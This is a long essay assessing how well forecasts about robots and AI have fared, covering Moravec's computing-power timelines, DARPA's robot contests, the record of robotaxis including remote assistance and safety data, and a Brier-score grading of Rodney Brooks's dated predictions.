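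The date was based on how fast computing was getting cheaper. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999) says that a typical personal computer would have to become at least a million times more powerful to match a brain, which takes about 20 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. The computers would arrive in 2019 at the fastest rate, 2029 at the middle rate and 2039 at the slowest. Moravec wrote that closing the gap would take about 30 or 40 years "at the present pace," although the 1990s pace of doubling every year would close it in 20.

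Large errors in estimating the brain's computing power change the forecast date relatively little. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg instead counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If Sandberg was right, the hardware would arrive only 7 to 13 years later than Moravec forecast.

### Forecasts from 1978 to 1999

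Moravec published several versions of this forecast.

| Forecast | Computing needed | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine article, 1978 | 1 million MIPS | Humanlike performance in as little as ten years, with a crash program |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 million MIPS | Humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer in forty years |
| Paper, 1998 | 100 million MIPS | Powerful enough home computers before 2030 |
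| *Robot*, 1999 | 100 million MIPS | Humanlike competence from a $1,000 computer by about 2040 |

The expected date became about 50 years later between the first forecast and the last. That comparison is a little unfair, because *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) described what was technically possible, and Moravec thought it would cost billions of dollars that nobody then spent. He also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explains that he had first scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger.

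In *Robot*, Moravec also predicted that progress would come in four generations of "universal robots," each lasting a decade and matching the brain of a different kind of animal.

| Generation | Begins around | MIPS | What the robots can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 2010 | 5,000 | Simple chores, but only in situations their programs cover |
| Mouse-like | 2020 | 100,000 | Adapt, by repeating whatever earned a reward |
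| Monkey-like | 2030 | 5 million | Rehearse a task in a mental simulation before trying it |
| Humanlike | 2040 | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalize |

Each generation needs 20 to 50 times as much computing as the one before. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade, so the schedule follows from the hardware trend.

### How the forecasts turned out

Computer hardware improved on the schedule Moravec had predicted. *Mind Children* projected a $10 million supercomputer with 10 million MIPS before 2010, and by 2004 Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2020 Nvidia launched a $699 graphics card capable of over 100 trillion simple operations a second, which is 100 million MIPS if each operation counts as an instruction. Graphics cards are less flexible than the general-purpose computers Moravec had in mind,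 but his forecast for the 2020s was still remarkably good.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec conceded that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 did not exist. "But, this time for sure!" he added, and forecast small home vacuum robots by 2005 and universal robots by 2010. The first Roomba came out three years before the 2005 date, though it did not learn its way around the house as he had imagined. In 2026 Moravec told an interviewer that his latest robot vacuum was the first to meet his hopes from the 1980s.

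His lizard-like robots were supposed to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By 2010, desktop computers had far more than 5,000 MIPS, but nobody sold a robot that could do all these chores. So the first premise to fail was that computing power was the only bottleneck. Underestimating the human brain's computing power can't explain the failure unless the estimate for a lizard's brain was also far too low.

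In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson noted that Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing speed was the limit there. Those researchers worked instead on problems where programs lacked knowledge, which faster chips don't supply. Moravec agreed that intelligence would need "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge," but still thought computing power would determine the rate of progress. The current shortage of robot data fits Hanson's objection well.

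Moravec's 1999 article explains why mobile robots were hard to sell. Buyers lost interest when they found that every change of route needed an expert. They also wanted six months without a serious failure, and sent back machines that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs. Moravec still thought that robots able to find their way reliably through unfamiliar buildings were less than a decade away, because he blamed most of the failures on weak computers and believed that computers would soon be powerful enough.

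### What cheap computing did bring

Moravec was right that machine perception needed more computing power. The network that transformed image recognition in 2012 relied largely on ideas from the 1980s, but it trained in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Vision was the problem that had prompted his calculations, and researchers made major progress on it roughly as he had predicted, once the hardware was cheap.

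He also foresaw how companies would train robots. His 1998 paper describes big computers "at the factory" that would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into many machines. These computers would be perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot. If the robot's computer had 100 million MIPS, the factory computer would do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is within the range Ege Erdil later estimated for everything a person learns by age 30.

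But Moravec did not expect neural networks to do the learning. Geoffrey Hinton was developing them down the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, and Moravec, like most people at the time, did not take them seriously. In 1998 he wrote that more specialized designs seemed much better for robots. Huxiu reports that he was surprised when ChatGPT could pass for a person in conversation, and that he now considers AI broadly on schedule. That is reasonable for AI as a whole, since *Mind Children* put human equivalence around 2028 and programs without bodies are already proving famous conjectures. In 1998 Moravec called his time scale "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run." It was too bold in the short run for robots, but it is too early to judge whether it was too timid in the long run.

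### The objection to dates drawn from biology

Others have tried to predict when AI would arrive by comparing computers with brains. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used several estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes a report that estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

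In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejects forecasting from the brain's computing power. He argues that the date of the first artificial mind depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at that level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed neatly. A mind might need far less computing than a brain if its builder knew exactly how to make one, or vastly more if the builder knew very little. The brain's computing power therefore can't be used to predict when anyone will succeed.

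Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary Moravec who forecasts humanlike AI for about 2010. Several readers objected that *Mind Children* gave that date only for a supercomputer and allowed forty years for human equivalence. They were right about the book, but the lizard-like robots forecast for 2010, which also failed to appear, would have illustrated Yudkowsky's point just as well.

Other readers defended computing power as the best single guide, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown much less. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, offered some evidence from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore mattered more for winning in 1995, but software mattered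 far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not play that well on any realistic computer.

The method works better as a guide to when serious attempts can begin. The writer Gwern reads Moravec's 1998 paper this way, as a forecast of when researchers would have the computers they needed, with finished systems following after an unknown delay. Rejecting the method does not imply later dates, since Yudkowsky, who rejected it, expected AI sooner than the long report did.

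### DARPA's contests

Forecasts like Moravec's take decades to check. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, produced evidence much faster by holding public contests in which it, not the robots' builders, chose the task.

| Contest | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | Drive 142 miles through the desert without a person in control | None of the 15 finalists finished, and the best went 7.4 miles |
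| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | Drive 132 miles through the desert in under 10 hours | Five of 23 finished, four of them in time; Stanford won in just under 7 hours |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | Drive 60 miles through a mock town in traffic, obeying the rules of the road, in under 6 hours | Six of 11 finished; Carnegie Mellon won in just over 4 hours |
| Robotics Challenge finals, June 2015 | Do eight disaster-response tasks in an hour, with help from remote operators | Three of 23 teams did all eight; KAIST, from South Korea, won in 44 minutes |

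Congress had set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. This looked absurd after DARPA's 2004 desert race, in which the best car covered about 5 percent of the course. In a book published that year, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Nineteen months after the race, five vehicles finished a similar course. DARPA's director compared the result to the Wright brothers' first flight and expected robotics to grow rapidly, as aviation had.

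In the Urban Challenge, driverless cars shared the road with dozens of cars driven by people. They turned left across traffic, merged, and took turns at intersections. Two months later, General Motors, which had sponsored the winning car, announced that it expected to have driverless cars on the road by about 2018. No carmaker was selling one by then, and the military also missed its 2015 goal.

The contest had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and each car had to finish the course only once. By the 3/n rule, 60 miles without a crash shows only that a car crashes less than once every 20 miles or so, and a human driver who crashed that often would have a terrible record. The win showed that a car could drive itself in simple traffic in 2007, but it was little help in predicting when people could use one. By Brooks's count, Waymo's driverless taxis were serving just five major American cities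 in 2025. A forecaster extrapolating from these races would have been far too pessimistic in 2004 about what cars could soon do and far too optimistic in 2007 about when they would be in use.

The Robotics Challenge went less smoothly. DARPA had planned it after the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, where robots could do little to help. Each robot had to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or clear debris, and climb stairs. Operators guided the robots from out of sight, while DARPA repeatedly interrupted the connection so the robots had to do some of the work themselves. Even so, many fell over, some while opening the door or stepping out of the vehicle, and almost none could get up again without help. The winner took five and a half minutes per task on average and avoided much of the walking by kneeling and rolling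 on wheels built into its legs.

Videos of the falls became popular, but Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, was hopeful. In an article that summer, he asked whether robotics was about to have its own version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms over 500 million years ago. He suggested that robots might improve quickly by sharing what they learned over the internet. He was right to expect learning to matter, since it has transformed how robots walk. But 11 years later, most humanoids are still in demonstrations and pilot projects.

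## Self-driving cars as a test of optimists and skeptics

Self-driving cars provide the longest public record of forecasts about robots outside factories. Roboticists and executives predicted when the cars would arrive, companies spent billions of dollars trying to meet those dates, and regulators now publish some of the results. Whether the optimists or the skeptics were more accurate depends on what people mean by "driverless."

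Engineers use a scale of driving automation from the standards body SAE International.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes briefly, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in some conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in some places and conditions, and stops safely if it has a problem | Nothing |
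| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

A level 3 car needs someone awake behind the wheel, while a level 4 car can drive with its passenger asleep or with nobody inside. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs a level 4 service in limited areas. According to Brooks, no company claims to have reached level 5.

People also disagree about how much help a driverless car may get. The word can have any of these meanings, each stricter than the one before:

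- Empty seat: Nobody in the car drives it or waits to take over.
- No remote driving: Nobody steers or brakes the car from a distance either.
- No human help: Nobody even gives the car advice during a trip.

All the American robotaxi services use remote assistance, in which a person advises a car when it signals for help but does not steer it. Brooks argues that this falls short of what level 4 promises, but the SAE standard explicitly allows remote assistance for level 4 cars and distinguishes it from remote driving. He has a better case about public expectations, since few people in 2017 imagined that the cars would need human advice.

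### Promises and warnings

Brooks presents a list of 20 forecasts that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and he counts none of those as met, either on time or since. The list illustrates the hype of the time and is not a random sample, but other prominent promises fared little better. In 2016 Ford promised a commercial ride service by 2021, using cars without steering wheels. In 2017 General Motors said it would launch driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year.

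Some roboticists were nearly as hopeful. Chris Urmson was technical director of the Carnegie Mellon team that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, and later led Google's self-driving project. In a 2015 TED talk, he said that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't need one. A year later he was more cautious, and suggested the technology might take three years to reach some places and 30 to reach others.

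In January 2017 Gill Pratt, who had run DARPA's Robotics Challenge and by then headed Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the car or computer industry was close to level 5, but that level 4 cars would probably be operating in particular places within a decade. Steven Shladover, a Berkeley researcher who had worked on automated driving for decades, wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves everywhere would not arrive until about 2075.

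| Forecast | Empty seat | No remote driving | No human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015: no need for a license by late 2019 | A year late in part of the Phoenix area, later elsewhere | Same | Not met |
| Ford, 2016: ride service by 2021 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| General Motors, 2017: taxis in dense cities in 2019 | About three years late, in one city, and since closed | Same, by the company's account | Not met |
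| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Pratt, 2017: level 4 in some places within a decade | Correct | Correct | Not met so far |
| Pratt, 2017: nobody close to level 5 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Shladover, 2016: no level 5 until about 2075 | Correct so far | Correct so far | Correct so far |

If "driverless" means only that the driver's seat is empty, the more modest promises were a few years late. Musk's promised number of cars was still too high by a factor of hundreds, since even Waymo had only about 3,000 in early 2026. If the word means that no human helps the car at all, every optimist was wrong, and so was Pratt's forecast for level 4.

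The skeptics' record looks better partly because they were talking about level 5, which is much harder. Shladover's forecast of 2075 has not been disproved after ten years, but the same would be true of almost any forecast for that year. Pratt's two forecasts were the most useful, because he expected robotaxis in some cities long before cars that could go anywhere. Someone who heard only the warning about level 5 might have concluded that no robotaxis were coming. In 2018, Brooks expected no robotaxi service with free choice of destination before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's looked and felt like one by 2025, but he does not count it because people help the cars.

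### The services in 2026

Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By February 2026 it had about 3,000 vehicles and was providing over 400,000 paid rides a week in six cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates for 13 metropolitan areas in September, which total over 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix.

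Waymo's growth has been uneven. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 rides in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But the total for July to September was 3 percent lower than in the previous quarter, and the cars had no passenger for 47.9 percent of their miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's four million miles a week in February were still only about one mile in every 15,000.

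Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the center of a major American city. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged the victim along the road. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and closed it in December 2024. Shepardson reports that Cruise agreed to pay California's utilities commission the maximum penalty of $112,500 for failing to give it complete information promptly. Losing the regulators' trust hurt the company far more than the penalty did.

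Amazon's Zoox uses vehicles without a steering wheel. In July 2026 federal regulators allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 of them commercially each year, and it began its first paid rides in Las Vegas in August, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Its San Francisco rides were still free.

Tesla calls the service it began in Austin in June 2025 fully autonomous, but Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that all its taxis had a person in a front seat or in a car following behind. In California, Tesla operates under the same kind of permit as a limousine company. A state official said in March that it was not running an autonomous vehicle service there, so by that account it did not meet even the empty-seat standard.

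Chinese companies have also built robotaxi services about as large as Waymo's. The largest of these, Baidu's Apollo Go, reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. But Chinese companies publish much less than Waymo about crashes and the help their cars get from humans.

### How safe the cars are

In February 2026, Waymo reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

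The company's own employees did this analysis, and people can dispute which human drivers make a fair comparison. But companies must report crashes to regulators, and the differences are too large for a slightly wrong comparison to explain. Waymo's cars also seem to be improving. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in California from July to September 2026, counting even minor contact. That was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which California has published this data.

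The evidence on deaths is weaker. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven. At that rate, 127 million miles of human driving would lead to one or two deaths on average, which is too few for a meaningful comparison.

A low average crash rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a situation that confuses the cars comes up once in 100,000 miles. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every eight years, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week would encounter it 40 times a week. Every car runs the same software, so they could all make the same mistake. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle.

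Freeways have been the clearest example. Waymo stopped using them on May 19, 2026, after several safety incidents, and began to return at the end of July. In November, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101, calling them an "imminent hazard," according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Cars move fast on freeways and construction crews rearrange the lanes, though freeways look easier than city streets because they have no pedestrians or traffic lights.

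### The night the lights went out

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, exposed a different weakness. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but these requests piled up and waiting cars blocked intersections. In a filing to California regulators, Waymo (2026) says that the requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

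Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them unrelated to dark traffic signals. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 percent of the 1,593 stops, so people had to retrieve a car after at most about 60. Emergency workers moved two cars themselves.

The cars could mostly handle dark traffic lights, but the company had not planned for so many requests at once. It has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power. These are easy fixes for the next power cut, but they may not help in a different kind of disaster. Brooks asks what would happen after an earthquake that also knocked out the phone network.

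### What the helpers do

Brooks probably saw remote assistance in use outside his house, on a steep street in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a pallet that stuck out past its side, and a Waymo coming downhill tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked toward the car until it backed up. It tried twice more, then waited, turned partly uphill, paused and drove away. He infers that a person had told the car where to go. A human driver would have understood much sooner that the truck was not going to move.

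Waymo's helpers also check whether a car is empty or clean and suggest paths around obstacles, which the car can reject. The company wrote to Senator Edward Markey that it does not use remote drivers, though specially trained staff could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. By February 2026 they had never done so outside training. In the same set of letters, Aurora (2026), the driverless-truck company that Urmson co-founded, says its helpers cannot drive its trucks at all. Tesla says its staff can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

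Waymo has disclosed enough to estimate how many cars each helper looks after. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000:

3,000 cars / 70 helpers ≈ 43 cars per helper

Many of those cars are parked or charging, however. If a car averages 15 miles per hour while driving, four million miles a week takes about 267,000 hours of driving:

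70 helpers × 168 hours a week = 11,760 hours of help

267,000 / 11,760 ≈ 23 moving cars per helper

400,000 rides / 11,760 ≈ 34 rides per hour of help, or 1.8 minutes of help per ride

At $30 an hour, 1.8 minutes of remote advice costs about 90 cents. Remote advice alone looks too cheap to decide whether robotaxis make money, although Brooks expects the intervention rate to decide this. Waymo also pays people to clean, charge, repair and tow its cars, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. These workers probably cost more than the remote helpers.

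The staffing figures do not show how often cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose this. Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles. If a request takes 30 seconds and helpers are busy half the time, each helper answers 60 requests an hour. The cars travel 340 miles for each hour a helper works, so that would be one answer about every 6 miles. That belief could be right, but helpers might instead spend most of their time waiting, in which case they would answer requests less often. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

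California publishes a narrower figure that covers only stops of two minutes or more, so it probably leaves out most quick advice. Hubbard counts 161,824 of these stops in which Waymo's remote team helped a car from July to September 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one stop every 200 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. Waymo says its cars now request help less often per mile, but the rate of these longer stops did not change from the previous quarter.

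### Whether help makes a car less than driverless

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he says the question that matters is whether the car and its remote helper are safe enough together. A helper's advice can cause harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote helper gave the car wrong information. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it.

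Still, calling Waymo's helpers drivers overstates their role. A driver must react within a fraction of a second, while a Waymo helper takes seconds to answer and the car keeps avoiding collisions in the meantime. If every helper disappeared, a Waymo should still be able to pull over safely, but the service would soon break down because cars that could not work out what to do would be stuck in the street. The power cut came close to testing this, and it mainly led to blocked intersections.

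Waymo's service is therefore driverless in the sense that matters most for labor costs and avoiding crashes, but it still depends on people. Executives in 2017 promised something closer to independence, so Brooks is right not to give them full credit. His argument is weaker when he treats the human help as a sign that the achievement is mostly an illusion. One person advising 23 moving cars is doing a very different job from 23 taxi drivers. If companies published how often their cars need advice, outsiders could see how quickly the cars are becoming independent.

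### What cars can teach about other robots

The long tail of rare situations will probably delay other robots too. Waymo's cars drove well on ordinary streets for years but still had trouble with construction zones and a pallet sticking out of a truck. Home robots will face rare situations of their own, such as a toddler asleep under a pile of laundry. If many people own these robots, such situations will come up every day, even if each owner almost never sees one.

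The use of maps in self-driving cars carries over partly to home robots. Waymo operates in areas it has mapped in detail, and its employees drive the cars there before the cars run with nobody in the driver's seat. A home robot can map a house by itself, as many robot vacuums do. But people move chairs and leave bags on the floor far more often than streets change, so a map of a home goes out of date faster.

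People usually blame the driver for a car crash, but they blame the company when the car is driverless. One badly handled crash helped shut down Cruise, even though another driver had hit the victim first. The maker of a home robot that injured a child could face the same reaction. But a home robot needs no driving permit, so it could reach customers sooner, and the public would have less data about its failures than California publishes about Waymo's.

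Driverless cars also provide a rough timetable for household robots. The first driverless service open to the public began 13 years after the Urban Challenge, and service reached 13 metropolitan areas after 19 years. If household robots took as long after their demonstrations of late 2025, the first dependable service would begin around 2038. That estimate rests on a single precedent, though, and today's robot companies start with much better AI than Google's car project had in 2009.

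Some of the differences make household robots harder. A car has to avoid touching things, so its software mainly has to predict where they will go, while a robot hand has to touch things and control the forces of contact. Brooks notes that a car has three controls, for steering, power and braking, whereas a humanoid has dozens of joints. Companies can also collect driving data by putting sensors on cars that people are driving anyway, but few people wear sensors while they do housework. A car in trouble can usually stop, but a humanoid that cuts its power may fall over.

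Other differences favor household robots. A car at 40 miles per hour can kill someone with one mistake, so it has to be extremely reliable before anyone removes the driver. A robot on a stable wheeled base that drops a sock can pick it up again, so a robot that folds laundry could be worth buying at a failure rate that no regulator would accept on a road. Waymo's record is therefore a closer guide to machines that move heavy loads among people than to laundry-folding robots.

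## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and how to score them

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), a list of 43 entries with forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel. He thought that pundits who made wild predictions about AI rarely had to answer for them, and he wanted people to hold him to his own. He promised to review his predictions every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95.

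He used three labels:

- NET, or "no earlier than" a year: It will not happen before that year begins.
- BY a year: It will happen before that year ends.
- NIML, or "not in my lifetime": It will not happen before 2050.

Some entries have both a NET and a BY date, which together form a window. The 43 entries contain 53 dates: 36 NET, ten BY, six NIML and one year without a label. So with about four in five of these dates, Brooks was predicting that something would not happen yet.

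Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had already come. He expected long delays for anything that nobody had shown in a lab, and shorter ones for technologies already used at scale. He also described a case where this approach would have failed. Engineers had defined a new addressing system for the internet by 1996, and his method would have predicted universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, the system still carried only about 2 to 20 percent of traffic, depending on the category.

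In each review, Brooks copies the original tables and colors each date he can judge to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He says he has never changed the wording, although later tables give the date for a restricted driverless taxi service as 2021 instead of 2022. That was probably a typing error, and it doesn't affect his verdict.

In July 2026, Brooks retired the tables and judged seven dates early. He marked six NET dates in 2027 or 2028 as correct and one BY date as missed. Some of these early judgments are very safe. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5 percent. Nineteen dates remain open, five of them NIML.

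### Robots in the home and at the front door

Three entries about robots have held so far. One describes "a robot that can navigate around just about any US home," with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. Brooks expected no lab demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. In January 2026, he wrote that nobody had demonstrated a home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can only scramble about. Those are good objections to a product, but the original entry only required the robot to get around.

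Brooks predicted that an elder care robot that physically helps with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would arrive no earlier than (NET) 2028. He marked the prediction correct 18 months early because he knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of these tasks. He had expected research funders to respond to the shortage of care workers, and now thinks such a robot will arrive much later than 2028.

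Brooks expected no lab demonstration of last-ten-yards delivery before 2025 and no deployment before 2028. The robot must carry a package from a vehicle into a house and put it down inside the front door. He mentions a 2019 film in which a humanoid gets out of a van and carries a package up three steps to the front stoop. He calls this theater, and the robot also did not go inside. The food delivery robots on the streets need one person to load them, another to unload them and a remote operator in case of trouble.

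Brooks does not always treat NET dates the way he defined them. In July 2026, he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had yet shown one in a lab. Under his definition, the lack of a demonstration makes those dates more likely to be correct, because NET 2030 is correct if nobody sells such a robot before 2030, even if nobody ever does. He seems to treat the dates as rough estimates of when the products will arrive, and as estimates they look too early.

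### The taxi that may or may not be driverless

One of Brooks's most contested entries is a driverless taxi service in a major US city with free choice of pickup and drop-off points, which he predicted no earlier than 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service resembles this and arrived eight years early, but he doesn't count it, partly because passengers can't choose their stops as freely as they can with a human driver. Brooks (2025) complains that a Waymo sometimes drops him half a block from his house, even in the rain. His objection is fair because free choice of stops was part of the entry.

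His other reason is that people help the cars remotely, but his standard for remote help has changed. In *predictions scorecard*, Brooks (2019) defined a truly driverless taxi as one with no human driver in it "or even operating it remotely." Waymo's helpers give advice but don't drive, so its cars would probably meet that definition. By 2021, however, he was rejecting Waymo's service near Phoenix because it had remote overseers. In July 2026, he decided to count services with remote help for a different entry, which says that driverless taxis will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He wrote that the world had changed, though he still expected to be right. If he applied the same rule to the NET 2032 entry, only his objection about stops would remain.

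He has also been inconsistent about cities. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) argued that Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where Waymo began, was not a major city. But he also noted that it was the 84th largest in the country, so it would count toward the 50 of the 100 biggest cities. Waymo's 13 operating areas may include more than 13 of those 100 cities, though probably far fewer than 50.

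Brooks could have made a better argument from his 2018 statement that his milestones for cars meant "viable sustainable businesses" whose owners were making money. If Waymo is still losing money, the NET 2032 milestone remains unmet, however little help the cars need. He set that condition before he knew the outcome, so nobody could accuse him of changing the criteria afterward.

### The end of deep learning and the next big thing

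Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories "that the era of Deep Learning is over." After a year, he admitted that more than 99 percent of popular stories still leaned toward the hype. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) declared the prediction correct, citing an article in The Economist about AI's limitations. But a technology can have limits without its era being over. In 2018, he had told a reader that he expected the hype to burst but the techniques to remain useful. The hype didn't burst either, and in January 2026 he wrote that it was at its peak.

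Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, "beyond deep learning," would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it already existed. He now counts large language models, which grew out of a 2017 paper, as that next big thing. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and was "lucky on that date."

He was also lucky with the grading, because language models are a form of deep learning. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) complained that every candidate so far derived from deep learning, and said he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing else came along. In the same review, published 11 months before ChatGPT came out, he found "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine" in large language models.

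### Why the list is hard to score

A NET forecast is correct if the event doesn't happen before the stated date, whatever the reason. Brooks recognized this in 2022, when he reviewed his predictions about freeway lanes for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves. Neither existed, but hardly anyone was trying to build them, so he asked whether he deserved credit.

The BY dates are riskier, and his record on them is mixed. By his account, eight of the ten are settled. One, that academics would be discussing the limits of deep learning, was dated 2017 and was already true when he published it. Three were clear successes: technical journalists wrote about those limits in 2018, Virgin Galactic flew people to the edge of space that December, and SpaceX put astronauts into orbit in 2020. He missed two. Boeing launched its first crew in 2024 instead of by 2022, and no company will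 be flying tourists to space more than once a week by the end of 2026. The other two are the disputed entries about deep learning.

Many entries also depend on each other. Five concern driverless taxi services, and all five hold if a taxi that gets remote help doesn't count as driverless. Scoring them as five successes would mostly count that one decision about remote help five times.

Brooks scores his predictions himself, and in 2022 he publicly asked whether he was guilty of confirmation bias. But not all of his scoring mistakes favor him. He marked himself too pessimistic for saying that venture capitalists would not learn before 2021 that a startup needs more than deep learning. He may have been right, given how much they have since invested in deep learning. He also says he was too optimistic in expecting conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025, though some chatbots could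 by then recall earlier conversations.

### A worked score

The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts that come with probabilities:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Brooks gave no probabilities, but if he was 90 percent sure of each prediction, a correct one would score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one would score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

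The table gives two verdicts on eight of Brooks's predictions. A strict judge requires every word of a prediction to be true, with no human help for driverless cars, while a lenient judge accepts anything that looks much like what he predicted. If a prediction's date has not yet arrived, the verdict is for December 2026.

| Entry | Brooks's date | Has it happened? Strict judge | Has it happened? Lenient judge |
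|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted driverless taxi service | NET 2022 | No | Yes, near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Driverless taxi with free choice of stops | NET 2032 | No | Yes, in San Francisco by 2025 |
| Home navigation, lab demonstration | NET 2026 | No | No |
| Elder care, several tasks | NET 2028 | No | No |
| Last ten yards of delivery, lab demonstration | NET 2025 | No | No |
| Technical press reports limits of deep learning | BY 2018 | Yes | Yes |
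| Popular press says deep learning's era is over | BY 2020 | No | Yes |
| Next big thing beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | No | Yes |

With the strict judge, Brooks is right about everything except the popular press and the next big thing:

(6 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 8 = 0.21

The lenient judge counts him right about those two but wrong about both taxi services, so he scores 0.21 again. A baseline for comparison is a forecaster who knows nothing about technology and is always 90 percent sure that the event will not happen by Brooks's date.

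| Forecaster | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Brooks's own rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
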